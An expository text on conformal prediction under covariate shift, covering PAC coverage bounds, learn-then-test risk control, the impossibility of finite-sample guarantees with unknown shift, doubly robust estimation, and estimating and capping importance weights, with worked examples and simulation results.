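The formula shows how the error shrinks as m grows, but it cannot certify any actual prediction set because the value of the constant C is unknown. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, September 2026) removed the constant.

The procedure takes the weighted quantile at level 1 − α + γ instead of 1 − α, where γ is a small safety margin. It leaves out the test input's weight, so every test input gets the same threshold. The proof requires a single concentration inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent variables is likely to stray from its expected value.

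Let q now be the score at which the target miscoverage is exactly α, and suppose the procedure produces a threshold that is too low. The threshold then lies below q. By construction, the calibration examples at or below the threshold carry at least a share 1 − α + γ of the total weight, so the examples with scores below q do too. Writing sᵢ for the score of example i and wᵢ for its weight, we can rearrange this to say that the average of

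Uᵢ = wᵢ · (1{sᵢ < q} − (1 − α + γ))

is zero or more, where 1{sᵢ < q} equals 1 if the score is below q and 0 otherwise. Weighting by w turns an average over the source into an average over the target, so the expected value of Uᵢ is (1 − α) − (1 − α + γ) = −γ. The threshold can therefore be too low only if the average of m independent, bounded variables exceeds its expected value by at least γ.

Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the variables, limits the probability of this to exp(−2mγ²/B²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the required margin. The unknown constant in the earlier proof came from having to control the weighted distribution of scores at all thresholds at once. Here it is enough to consider the single fixed score q.

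The guarantee carries over to weighted conformal prediction at the same raised level, because including the test input's weight can only raise the threshold.

### An average of the largest weights

Hoeffding's inequality is too loose to be useful when B is large. The margin γ must be smaller than α, because otherwise the raised level reaches 1 and the set contains every answer. With B = 21 and α = δ = 0.05, getting γ below α takes about 264,000 calibration examples.

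Bernstein's inequality does much better because it uses the variance as well as the range. Apart from small terms involving γ, the variance of Uᵢ is at most m times the variance of coverage given in the previous section, which we can rearrange as

α² · K² + (1 − 2α) · E_Q[w · 1{missed}],

where K² is the average weight over the target. The second expectation depends on which inputs the prediction sets miss, and this is unknown in advance. However, the misses make up a share α of the target, so the expectation is largest if they fall on exactly the share α with the largest weights. Replacing it by that maximum gives a bound that depends on the average weight within this share, which we will call the tail average. B still appears, but only in a term that matters less as m grows.

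Pournaderi illustrates the difference with a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, with no other change between the two. The weight is about 21 inside the subgroup and 0.99 outside it. With α = 0.05, the 5% of the target with the largest weights consists of the subgroup, at 1.05%, and another 3.95% with ordinary weights. The tail average is

(1.05 × 20.99 + 3.95 × 0.99) / 5 ≈ 5.2.

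The m calibration examples are therefore about as informative for the guarantee as m/5.2 unweighted examples, whereas rejection sampling keeps only m/21. For δ = 0.05, the Bernstein margin falls below α at about 670 calibration examples, while rejection sampling needs 1,240 on average. One would use the weighted quantile at level 97.8% with 2,000 examples and at level 95.9% with 20,000.

The same paper proves a lower bound on what any method of this kind can achieve. Consider any rule that uses the calibration data to choose one threshold for all inputs. For m above a certain size, there is a distribution of scores for which the rule's miscoverage differs from α by at least

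√(K² · α(1 − α)/m) / (4√2)

with probability at least 1/4. The proof constructs two score distributions that require different thresholds but that m examples cannot reliably tell apart. A PAC rule has to be safe for both, so it must sometimes give higher coverage than necessary for one of them.

The lower bound shows that the error cannot shrink faster than 1/√m, but it is well below the upper bound. It involves K², which is 1.2 in the subgroup example, while the upper bound involves the tail average, which is 5.2. With 20,000 examples, the lower bound requires a deviation of only 0.03 percentage points, compared with a safety margin of 0.85 points. Part of this gap comes from loose constants. The weighted quantile needs the tail average if the misses fall on the inputs with the largest weights, but whether another rule could avoid it is an open question. K² and the tail average coincide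 when every weight is either 0 or B. Rejection sampling is then also efficient, because it discards only examples with zero weight.

### Losses other than miscoverage

Many applications need a limit on something other than the frequency of missed answers. A bank that blocks suspicious payments, for example, may want to limit its false positive rate, the share of legitimate payments it blocks. The learn-then-test framework provides PAC guarantees for such quantities.

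The user chooses a loss L(x, y; λ), where λ is an adjustable setting, such as the fraud score above which the bank blocks a payment. The risk of a setting is its expected loss, and the goal is a setting with risk at most α. One common version works as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, list the candidate settings from the most cautious to the least.
2. Go down the list, and for each setting compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α.
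3. Stop at the first setting whose p-value is above δ, and use the one before it.

The procedure needs no correction for multiple testing, because it can reach an unsafe setting only by wrongly passing the first unsafe setting on the list, and the probability of that error is at most δ. The argument also holds if the risk does not increase steadily down the list. When the loss is miscoverage and λ is the threshold, F(k; m, α) is a valid p-value, and the procedure reproduces the Clopper–Pearson sets, up to the spacing of the candidate thresholds.

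*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework by multiplying each calibration loss L by its importance weight w. The average of w · L over the source equals the average of L over the target, so testing the weighted losses tests the target risk. The method uses every calibration example and needs no target labels.

A weighted loss can take any value between 0 and B, so the binomial distribution no longer applies. The p-value that Almeida and colleagues prefer comes from a betting argument, in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the weighted losses will be low, at odds that would be fair if the risk were exactly α. If the risk is higher than α, the gambler loses money on average, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, reaching 20 units is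 therefore enough to reject the hypothesis that the setting is unsafe.

The false positive rate needs one more step, because it is an average over legitimate payments only. It is at most α exactly when the average of 1{legitimate} · (1{blocked} − α) over all payments is zero or less, and one can weight and test this average.

Almeida and colleagues tested their method on a synthetic fraud detection task, where they limited the false positive rate, and on image classification, where they limited miscoverage. The method was consistently less conservative than baselines that used rejection sampling, missing fewer fraudulent payments and giving smaller prediction sets.

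A weaker guarantee bounds the risk on average over calibration sets, just as marginal coverage holds on average over them. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) provides it for losses that are monotone in λ. Under covariate shift, this guarantee holds even with unbounded weights, while the PAC guarantees above all require a finite B. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) drops the monotonicity condition, but its extension to distribution shift again requires bounded weights.

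*Certify or Refuse* (2026) applies high-probability control to systems that can decline to answer. It limits the error rate among the cases a model answers and requires the model to answer a minimum share of all cases. The method divides the allowed failure probability δ among uncertainty about the weights, the tests of the error rate and the tests of the share answered.

Like weighted conformal prediction, these methods need a target distribution that does not depend on the calibration data, so they do not apply to systems that learn from the results of their own decisions. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) develops a method for such systems and reports that it kept the risk within the limit with high probability on three datasets.

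### Which method gives the smallest sets

Pournaderi compared the methods in simulations of the subgroup example, with α = δ = 0.05 and the noisiest answers inside the subgroup. The table gives the median width of each method's prediction intervals, relative to intervals from the weighted quantile without a safety margin. That baseline falls short of 95% coverage on about half of all calibration sets. Every method in the table met its PAC guarantee, up to simulation error.

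| Calibration examples | Raised weighted quantile | Rejection sampling | Learn-then-test | Source level α/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| 5,000 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.88 |
| 20,000 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.82 |

This design favours the weighted quantile, because the tail average is only a quarter of B. Under a smooth shift with B = 4.1 and a tail average of 4.0, rejection sampling gave narrower intervals, at 1.10 compared with 1.13 for the weighted quantile with 2,000 examples. The binomial bound is exact, while general concentration inequalities are somewhat loose, so the weighted quantile needs a clear advantage in sample size to give narrower intervals. Pournaderi estimates that for small α and δ = 0.05 it does so when the tail average is below about 0.45 times B.

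In Pournaderi's simulations, learn-then-test did worse than rejection sampling, the opposite of what Almeida and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is the choice of p-value. Pournaderi tested two versions based on concentration inequalities but not the betting version. The simulations therefore don't settle how importance-weighted learn-then-test compares with the other methods.

Capping the largest weights can improve both rejection sampling and the weighted quantile. Capping changes the target distribution slightly, and one corrects for this by subtracting from α the total variation distance between the original and capped targets, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. In the subgroup example, a cap of 1 removes the subgroup's extra weight and shifts the target by a distance of only 0.01. Rejection sampling then keeps nearly all the calibration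 examples and aims for 4% miscoverage instead of 5%. With 2,000 examples, this reduced its relative width from 1.37 to 1.12, compared with 1.14 for the weighted quantile with its own best cap.

Ignoring the weights and calibrating on the source for 4% miscoverage worked just as well at that sample size. When a shift affects only 1% of the target, making a small allowance for it can be more efficient than trying to correct it. However, the allowance does not shrink with more data, and at 20,000 examples the weighted quantile gave the narrowest intervals. The shortcut may not be available for a larger shift, as in another simulation where the total variation distance was 0.38, far more than α.

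Rejection sampling with capped weights gave the narrowest intervals in every test on four UCI datasets with artificial shifts. Its intervals were still wider than those without a safety margin, by 51% on the abalone dataset and 8% on a power plant dataset. The tests used α = 0.1, values of B between 7 and 58, and calibration sets of 500 to 4,000 examples.

Rejection sampling is also random, so it can give different thresholds on the same data, whereas the weighted quantile always gives the same one. Pournaderi ran rejection sampling 300 times on the same 5,000 calibration examples from the subgroup design, changing only which examples were randomly kept. The true coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%, and the widest intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as the narrowest. An analyst who reran the procedure and kept the narrowest result would lose the guarantee.

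The weighted quantile's guarantee requires K² and the tail average, while rejection sampling without a cap needs only the weights and B. One can estimate K² and the tail average from unlabelled source inputs and reserve part of δ for the estimation error, but this takes many inputs when subgroups are rare. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs, half for choosing the cap and half for the estimates, the second half contains only 2.5 members of the subgroup on average. In the design with 5,000 calibration examples, the certified intervals then had a relative width of 1.29, wider than with rejection sampling. With 100,000 unlabelled inputs the two methods were about equal, and with a million the weighted quantile was clearly better, at 1.12 compared with 1.18.

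B must be known. The largest weight in a sample can't replace it, because a rarer input may have a larger weight. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, avoid this requirement by learning capped weights, but those weights are estimates.

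## Why an unknown covariate shift rules out finite-sample guarantees

Both weighted conformal prediction and the PAC methods need the importance weights, or at least reliable bounds on them. A hospital that passes its model to a clinic usually has neither, though it can try to estimate the weights from its own labelled records and the clinic's unlabelled ones. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proved that no method can use such data to construct informative prediction sets with a finite-sample guarantee that holds for every covariate shift.

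### The impossibility result

The theorem concerns methods that see a finite number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Inputs and answers are continuous, and the covariate-shift assumption holds exactly. Any kind of input that occurs in the target also occurs in the source, so the density ratio w exists. Otherwise, w can take any shape and be arbitrarily large.

Suppose that a method's prediction sets are PAC in the target, with parameters α and δ, for every pair of distributions that meets these conditions. Then for every such pair, and for almost every possible answer y,

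Pr(the set for a new target input contains y) ≥ 1 − α − δ.

The probability is over the data and the new input, and "almost every" means that the exceptions have a total length of zero. With α = δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.90, so a model of house prices would have to include almost every price, however low or high, in at least 90% of its prediction sets.

The bound applies to every distribution the method might be used on, including those with no shift, so the guarantee makes the sets useless even on easy problems. A rule that ignores the data nearly attains the bound. With probability δ, it returns an empty set for all inputs. Otherwise, independently for each input, it returns the set of all answers with probability 1 − α and an empty set with probability α. This rule satisfies the PAC guarantee, and with α = δ = 0.05 its sets contain any given answer with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

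Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, proved a parallel result for marginal coverage. If a method has coverage of at least 1 − α under every such shift, then for almost every y, its prediction set contains y with probability at least 1 − α. When y can be any real number, the expected length of the set is infinite, because it equals this probability integrated over the real line. If the set is an interval, its lower end must lie below any given number with probability at least 1 − α, so it is minus infinity with at least that probability. Likewise, the upper end is plus infinity with probability at least 1 − α. The interval is therefore the entire real line with probability at least 1 − 2α, which is 80% when α = 0.1.

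### The proof

The proof turns a prediction set into a statistical test, and then uses a theorem about what such tests can do:

1. A PAC set misses the truth with probability at most α + δ overall, because its miscoverage exceeds α with probability at most δ. It is therefore enough to consider marginal coverage with error rate a = α + δ.
2. Covariate shift means that, given the input, the answer is independent of which population the example came from. One can test this hypothesis with the prediction set and one new labelled example. If the example comes from the target, reject the hypothesis when the answer lies outside the set. If it comes from the source, reject with probability a. When the hypothesis is true, the test rejects with probability at most a.
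3. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if a test of conditional independence has this property for every continuous distribution, it also rejects with probability at most a when the hypothesis is false. The set must therefore contain the target answer with probability at least 1 − a even if target answers are unrelated to source answers.
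4. The data contain no target answers, so changing them does not change the prediction sets. Suppose that all target answers lie in a narrow range around some number y. The sets must still cover them, and since y was arbitrary, the sets must contain almost every number.

The third step holds because no two examples share exactly the same continuous input, so the data cannot be used to separate the effect of the population from that of the input. Tests of ordinary independence do not have to separate the two, and they can have a guaranteed error rate and still detect dependence.

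For example, suppose the range of a single input is divided into a trillion thin strips, with a random half marked A and the rest B. All target inputs fall in A strips, and all but a billionth of source inputs fall in B strips. Answers are close to 10 in B strips and close to 1,000 in A strips. The covariate-shift assumption holds exactly, since an input in a given strip has the same distribution of answers in both populations. But a sample of a few thousand inputs will almost never include two from the same strip, so it gives no information about which strips are A and which are B. The data look the same as they would if there were no shift and all answers were close to 10. Any method that gives short intervals around 10 in that case will also give them in this one, and will miss nearly every target answer.

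### What each premise contributes

If the weights are known, the third step of the proof fails, because Shah and Peters' theorem applies only when the joint distribution is unrestricted apart from continuity. In the example, inputs in A strips would have a known weight of a billion, so weighted conformal prediction would return infinite sets for them. When the known weights are moderate, the method can safely return small sets.

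A known upper bound B on the weights is also enough, because one can calibrate for source miscoverage of α/B. With B = 21 and α = δ = 0.05, a finite threshold requires at least 1,257 labelled source examples. Knowing only that some finite bound exists does not help, because the weights in the example are bounded and a similar example exists for any sample size.

The impossibility result requires continuous inputs. If the inputs take only a few values, one can calibrate a separate threshold for each value on the source data, and these thresholds remain valid however the mix of values changes. With ten values and α = δ = 0.05, guaranteeing all ten thresholds at once takes 104 examples of each value. This approach is often impractical, because six variables with five categories each already have 15,625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues note that a similar impossibility result holds for discrete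 answers.

Target labels remove the problem entirely, because one can then calibrate on the target itself and ignore the source and the weights.

Park and colleagues' method has a finite-sample PAC guarantee with weights estimated from unlabelled data. This is consistent with the theorem because the guarantee assumes that the densities vary little within each of the method's bins, and the strips violate this assumption. The method works for a restricted class of shifts, which the user has to specify.

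### Combining two estimates

Qiu and colleagues relax the remaining premise, the finite-sample requirement. They replace the PAC guarantee with an asymptotic one, in which the probability that miscoverage is at most α must be at least 1 − δ only in the limit as the sample grows. Their method, PredSet-1Step, estimates each candidate threshold's miscoverage on the target distribution and adds a margin for sampling error.

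There are two obvious ways to estimate the target miscoverage of a threshold. One is to train a model ê(x) on the source labels to predict the probability that the threshold misses the answer at input x, and average its predictions over the target inputs. The other is to average the observed source misses with estimated weights ŵ(x). Each relies entirely on one estimated function. The combined estimate uses both:

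(average of ê(x) over target inputs) + (average of ŵ(x) · (1{missed} − ê(x)) over source examples).

The second term is the one-step correction. It uses the model's errors on the source examples to estimate its average error on the target. If ê is correct, these errors average zero whatever the weights. If ŵ is correct, the two averages of ê cancel and leave the weighted misses. In general, the bias of the combined estimate is the source average of

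(ŵ(x) − w(x)) · (e(x) − ê(x)),

where e(x) is the true probability of a miss at x. This is a product of two errors, so it is small if both are fairly small, and zero if either is zero.

Suppose that there are two kinds of input, as in the earlier examples, and that both functions are somewhat wrong:

| | Easy inputs | Difficult inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the source | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| True weight | 0.5 | 2 |
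| Estimated weight | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| True miss rate | 2% | 8% |
| Estimated miss rate | 3% | 6% |

Difficult inputs make up two thirds of the target, so the true target miscoverage is 6%. With a large sample, the model alone gives 5% and the weights alone give 5.6%. The correction adds 0.8 points to the model's figure, so the combined estimate is 5.8%. If the model and the weights were each half as wrong, the errors of their separate estimates would halve, to 0.5 and 0.2 points, and the error of the combined estimate would fall to a quarter of its size, from 0.2 to 0.05 points.

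This matters because flexible machine learning models usually converge slowly. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the total number of source and target examples, and a bias that shrinks more slowly would eventually dominate it. The product shrinks faster than 1/√n if each of its factors shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, 1/√n is 0.01 and n^(−1/4) is 0.1.

The full procedure is as follows:

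1. Randomly split the source and target examples into folds, usually five or ten.
2. For each fold, use the other folds to train a classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs, which gives ŵ, and to train ê for each candidate threshold.
3. Compute the combined estimate on the fold itself, and average the results over the folds.
4. Add a multiple of the standard error (1.645 for δ = 0.05) to get an approximate upper confidence bound on the target miscoverage of each threshold.
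5. Start at the highest threshold and move down the list for as long as the bound stays below α. Use the last threshold that passes.

Cross-fitting means training on some folds and evaluating on another. Without it, a flexible model could fit the same misses used to check it, and the correction would be too small. As in learn-then-test, the last step needs no adjustment for testing many thresholds.

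### Which method is doubly robust

An estimator is doubly robust if it converges to the right value whenever at least one of two estimated functions converges to the truth. Qiu and colleagues' combined estimate of miscoverage has this property. PredSet-1Step as a whole generally does not, because it also needs a valid confidence bound. If one function's estimate converges to something wrong, the error in the other no longer has a negligible effect, and the miscoverage estimate may not follow a normal distribution with the calculated standard error.

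They identify two exceptions. In the first, one of the functions is known, for example because researchers recorded everyone's inputs and then chose at random, with known probabilities, whose outcomes to measure. In the second, both functions come from simple parametric models, at least one of which is correct, and a bootstrap replaces the usual standard error.

Yang and colleagues' method is doubly robust as a whole. It uses nearly the same formula without the margin and takes the lowest threshold whose estimated target coverage reaches 1 − α. They prove that coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most a multiple of the product of the two estimation errors plus a term proportional to 1/√n. Coverage therefore approaches 1 − α if either function is estimated consistently, however slowly. By their account, Lei and Candès's method for estimated weights has a coverage error on the order of the smaller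 of the two errors, a result proved only for scores based on quantile regression. If the errors are 0.1 and 0.2, the smaller is 0.1 and the product is 0.02.

This robustness comes with a weaker form of guarantee. With α = δ = 0.05 and a large sample, PredSet-1Step keeps miscoverage at or below 5% on about 95% of datasets, usually with a little to spare. Yang and colleagues' method keeps miscoverage close to 5%, but slightly above it on roughly half of datasets. A user who must not exceed a fixed error rate therefore needs PredSet-1Step, while one who wants small sets with the right average coverage will prefer Yang and colleagues' method.

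### Simulations

Qiu and colleagues tested PredSet-1Step on simulated classification problems with three labels and α = δ = 0.05. Each dataset had 500 to 4,000 examples, about half of them labelled source examples, and they simulated 200 datasets of each size. The main design had 20 inputs, two of which shifted, and the largest true weight was 4.

PredSet-1Step came close to the required 95% confidence once it had about 2,000 examples. A variant, PredSet-TMLE, which keeps each estimated miscoverage between 0 and 1, performed similarly. The two simpler estimates, one using only the model and the other only the weights, had confidence below 90% even with 4,000 examples. Unweighted PAC sets did worse as the sample grew, because their threshold approached the correct one for the source, which was too low for the target. An extension of Park and colleagues' rejection sampling, with a similar correction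 for estimated weights, did worst up to 2,000 examples, but its confidence seemed to approach 95% after that.

A second design, with three inputs and functions that none of the fitted models matched exactly, gave similar results. In a third design, which had no shift, ordinary PAC sets did best at every sample size, as expected, and PredSet-1Step performed comparably with about 2,000 or more examples. With 200 datasets, an observed confidence of 95% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so these experiments can detect only large failures.

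Yang and colleagues compared their method with weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights, on synthetic data with 2,000 examples and on the airfoil measurements that Tibshirani and colleagues used. The target coverage was 90%, and the table gives averages over 500 runs. Only one of the two versions of their method uses separate parts of the data to fit the score, fit the two functions and choose the threshold.

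| Method | Synthetic: coverage | Synthetic: width | Airfoil: coverage | Airfoil: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, three separate parts | 90% | 3.30 | 90% | 25.79 |
| Doubly robust, all data for every step | 90% | 3.29 | 94% | 27.85 |
| Weighted conformal | 97% | 7.41 | 99% | 47.71 |

The weighted conformal intervals were infinite more than half the time on the synthetic data and more than 90% of the time on the airfoil data. For the widths in the table, infinite values were set to 10 for the synthetic data and 50 for the airfoil data.

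This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of the doubly robust method. With the true weights and, say, 250 calibration examples, well under 1% of the synthetic test inputs should get infinite intervals, so the estimated weights were probably far too extreme. The synthetic problem is also very easy. Its answers are linear in the inputs, plus noise with constant spread, so a well-fitted linear model makes errors of the same size in the source and the target, and an unweighted threshold would also have given about 90% coverage. The airfoil results are therefore more informative.

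### The South African HIV study

Qiu and colleagues also applied their method to a study that followed people in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, who did not have HIV at the start. The task was to use six variables, including age, sex, wealth, and how common HIV and its treatment were in the person's community, to predict who became infected between 2004 and 2011. The source data came from urban and rural communities, and the target data came from communities on the edges of towns. The researchers constructed the prediction sets without the target outcomes, then used those outcomes to measure coverage.

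The main analysis included only target communities where treatment coverage was below 15%, to create a severe shift. This left 1,418 people in the target, and calibration used the same number from the source. The full analysis used 5,136 people from each. The required coverage was 95%, with 95% confidence. The table gives the measured coverage with its 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Low-treatment communities | All target communities |
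|---|---|---|
| PredSet-1Step | 96.0% (94.8–96.9) | 94.1% (93.4–94.7) |
| PredSet-TMLE | 95.4% (94.2–96.4) | 93.8% (93.1–94.4) |
| Unweighted PAC | 91.9% (90.4–93.2) | 93.0% (92.3–93.6) |

In the low-treatment communities, PredSet-1Step's correction eliminated the coverage shortfall by including any outcome to which the model gave a probability of at least 9.5%, compared with 19.5% for the unweighted sets. Since there are only two possible outcomes, some of the extra coverage comes from sets that contain both and therefore rule out neither.

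In the full target population, all three methods fell short of 95%, and the correction closed only about half of the gap. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the improvement was small because the variables that shifted most had little to do with infection, and that a shortfall remained because the covariate-shift assumption may not hold exactly. The second explanation fits the contrast between the two analyses. In the first, much of the shift came from selecting communities by a recorded variable, a kind of shift that weights can correct. The full population differs from the source only in ways that arose naturally, and some of these may not be recorded.

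### What holds at a given sample size

Under an asymptotic guarantee, the method works about as well as promised on each distribution once the sample is large enough, but no single sample size is enough for all distributions. Shah and Peters proved the corresponding result for tests of conditional independence: a test has no power if its error rate must approach the promised level uniformly over all continuous distributions, even if only as the sample grows. The same argument applies to prediction sets. PredSet-1Step avoids this problem by assuming that both estimated functions converge fast enough, which excludes cases like the strips at any realistic sample size.

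When the assumption holds, Qiu and colleagues bound the shortfall in confidence by a constant times n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two estimation errors. The constant is unspecified and the errors are unknown, so a user cannot use the bound to certify the sets they have built. The bound can also shrink slowly. If both errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/3), which is realistic for a smooth function of one variable, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/12), and halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. The true shortfall may well shrink faster, since Qiu and colleagues expect that the bound can be improved.

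Small samples can also cause failures that the theory does not predict. When Yang and colleagues chose their regression model's tuning parameter by cross-validation, average coverage on the airfoil data fell to 84%, against a target of 90%. They could measure this because they had the hidden labels. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, 2,000 examples were enough, but no weight exceeded 4, and a more severe shift could require many more.

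## Learning the weights from data

When the density ratio is unknown, users of weighted conformal prediction have to estimate it from unlabelled inputs from both populations. Estimated weights did as well as the true ones in the airfoil experiment. But estimation is much harder when the inputs have many dimensions, or when the target often produces inputs that are rare in the source, because the largest weights then depend on the fewest source examples.

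### How to estimate a density ratio

The most common approach is to train a classifier to distinguish target inputs from source inputs. If η(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from the target, Bayes' rule gives the weight

ŵ(x) = (number of source inputs / number of target inputs) · η(x) / (1 − η(x)),

where the counts refer to the classifier's training data. With equal numbers, a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. These odds are very sensitive when η is close to 1, as Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, point out. If the true probability is 0.99 and the classifier gives 0.9999, the probability is off by less than 0.01, but the weight is 9,999 instead of 99.

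Least-squares fitting looks for the function ŵ with the smallest average squared distance from the true ratio w. This seems to require knowing w, but expanding the square gives

½ E_P[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E_P[ŵ²] − E_Q[ŵ] + ½ E_P[w²],

because weighting by w turns a source average into a target average. The last term does not depend on ŵ, so one can minimise the first two, which are averages over available inputs.

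Kernel mean matching assigns a weight to each calibration input without fitting a weight function. It chooses the weights so that the weighted averages of a large family of smooth functions over the calibration inputs match their plain averages over the target inputs. A kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs, defines this family. The largest remaining mismatch is called the maximum mean discrepancy. Each weight must lie between 0 and a limit B, and the weights must average about 1. Since the method does not compute a weight for a new input, the threshold is a weighted quantile of the calibration scores alone.

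### What an error in the weights costs

Lei and Candès proved that weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights has coverage of at least

1 − α − ½ · E_P|ŵ(x) − w(x)|.

Suppose the true weights and the estimated weights ŵ both average 1 over the source, and ŵ is learned from data other than the calibration set. Then ŵ is the exact density ratio for some other target distribution, under which coverage is at least 1 − α. Under the real target, the probability of a miss is at most α plus the total variation distance between the two target distributions. This distance is half the average absolute difference between the true and estimated weights over the source.

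In the two-group example from the previous section, the estimated weights were off by 0.1 for two thirds of the source and by 0.2 for the rest. The average absolute error is 0.133, so coverage falls by at most 6.7 percentage points. The actual effect was only 0.4 points, since the miscoverage was 6% and the estimate using these weights was 5.6%. The bound is loose here because it covers the worst case, where misses are concentrated on inputs whose weights are too low.

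A good score also limits the coverage error that bad weights cause. Lei and Candès estimate two quantiles of the answer at each input. Their score is the distance by which the answer falls outside the interval between these quantiles (negative if it falls inside). If the estimated quantiles are accurate, a share 1 − α of the scores is at or below zero at every input, so the threshold is close to zero whatever the weights are, and coverage is approximately correct.

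A user cannot measure the error in the bound directly on held-out data, because nobody observes the true weight at any input. The least-squares loss of ŵ can be computed on a held-out sample, but it differs from the squared error by ½ E_P[w²], which is also unknown and may be infinite. Rare inputs with very large weights can dominate both quantities, and a sample may contain none of them.

### A small shift with enormous weights

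Wang and Goel give an example in which the weights become arbitrarily large while the shift stays small. The source inputs are uniform on the unit square. In the target, 90% of inputs come from the same distribution and 10% are uniform on a small square of side r in one corner. The total variation distance between source and target is 0.1 × (1 − r²), and the weight is 0.9 + 0.1/r² inside the small square and 0.9 elsewhere. As r shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the distance rises only from 0.099 to 0.100, but the largest weight rises from about 11 to about 1,001.

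Suppose r is 0.01 and we fit the weights by least squares to 1,000 inputs from each population. About 100 target inputs fall in the corner, but there is a 90% chance that no source input does. The loss rewards large weights on target inputs and penalises large squared weights on source inputs, so if no source input falls in the corner, nothing penalises a large weight there. Wang and Goel prove that the fit then gives the corner the largest weight possible, which is 10,000, and gives every input outside it a weight of zero. This happens even though the fit has only one free parameter and can represent the true ratio. Half the average absolute error in the weights is 0.9, so Lei and Candès's bound allows coverage to fall by 90 percentage points.

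Even with the true weights, a small calibration set can lead to low coverage here. A set of 100 examples has a 1% chance of including one from the corner, and that example would carry about 92% of the total weight. If scores are lowest in the corner, as in Wang and Goel's construction, the threshold for 90% coverage drops to that example's score or below, and actual coverage drops to about 10%. The marginal guarantee still holds because such calibration sets are rare.

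### Capping the weights

As a remedy, Wang and Goel choose a cap B of at least 1 and fit only functions that never exceed it. This differs from the common practice of fitting ordinary weights and capping them afterwards, when an extreme fit may already have distorted the weights everywhere else, as in the corner example.

Capping introduces a bias, since the capped weights give too little importance to some target inputs. True weights average 1 over the source, so the amount removed by capping is

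bias = 1 − E_P[min(w, B)].

One can estimate the bias as one minus the mean fitted weight over a fresh sample of source inputs. The method then raises the coverage target by this estimate. Raising it by only half the bias, as Lei and Candès's formula might suggest, may not be enough, because the formula requires weights that average 1. Rescaling the capped weights to average 1 changes them further, and the total variation distance can be as large as the full bias.

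In the corner example with r = 0.01 and B = 5, the mean capped weight is 0.900 and the bias is 0.100, so the target has to rise from 80% to 90%. The unweighted method would do about as well with the same increase. Capping is more useful when weights decline gradually from a peak. In an example from Wang and Goel, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the density ratio is 1/(2√x). The average squared weight is infinite, and ignoring the weights can lower coverage by up to 25 points. The bias from capping is 1/(4B), so a cap of 10 reduces the necessary increase to 2.5 points.

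Suppose the fitted weights differ from the true capped weights by at most ε on average. Wang and Goel's method raises the coverage target by the estimated bias plus 5ε. They prove that, with high probability over the data, coverage is then between 1 − α and 1 − α + 2 · bias + 12ε. The required sample sizes depend on B but not on how large the true weights are.

The guarantee assumes covariate shift, continuous scores, a bias of at most ½, and a class of functions that contains the true ratio and is not too complex. If the class does not contain the true ratio, the guaranteed coverage drops by 2√(2Δ), where Δ is the extra least-squares loss of the best capped function in the class. A Δ of 0.001 lowers coverage by about 9 percentage points, and users cannot estimate Δ from their data. The constants are also so large that, for B = 5, ε = 0.01 and a 5% failure probability at each step, the proof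 requires about 35 million labelled calibration examples and more than 10¹⁵ unlabelled source inputs. Wang and Goel did not try to optimise these constants, but with their current values the theorem cannot certify a prediction set in practice.

### Experiments with capped weights

The case for using the method therefore depends on experiments, all with a coverage target of 80% and 30 trials per setting. In the synthetic experiment, source inputs followed a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, and the target mean differed by up to 2 in one dimension. Each method had 600 examples. With uncapped weights, coverage varied widely between trials. This is not surprising, since at the largest shift even the true weights would leave an effective sample size of only about 11. Unweighted coverage was stable but fell further below 80% as the shift grew. Capping the weights reduced both problems,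 though small caps gave somewhat lower average coverage and large caps gave more variation.

The iWildCam dataset contains 203,029 photographs of 182 animal species from cameras around the world. In each trial, Wang and Goel took 20 camera locations as the source and 20 locations unseen in training as the target. Unweighted sets fell well short of 80% coverage on average. Capped weights, uncapped weights and a competing method based on quantile regression all averaged close to 80%, and the capped weights varied least from trial to trial. Coverage depended on the choice of cap, and caps of 40 and 80 gave significant undercoverage.

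Cross-validation is unreliable for choosing B because the loss is very noisy when large weights are allowed. Wang and Goel suggest adding to the loss a penalty proportional to B. On the synthetic data, one penalty strength worked well across sample sizes, but users would still have to choose the strength for their own data.

### Weights for known subpopulations

Estimating the weights is far easier if the shift only changes the proportions of known groups, such as schools in a city. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* gives each calibration example in group k the weight q_k/n_k, where q_k is the group's share of the target and n_k is its number of calibration examples. The threshold is the weighted 1 − α quantile of the scores, computed without the new case's own weight, so the method requires only the target shares, not the group of each new case. In the two-hospital example, the second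 hospital would need to know how common the unrecorded condition is among its patients, but not which patients have it.

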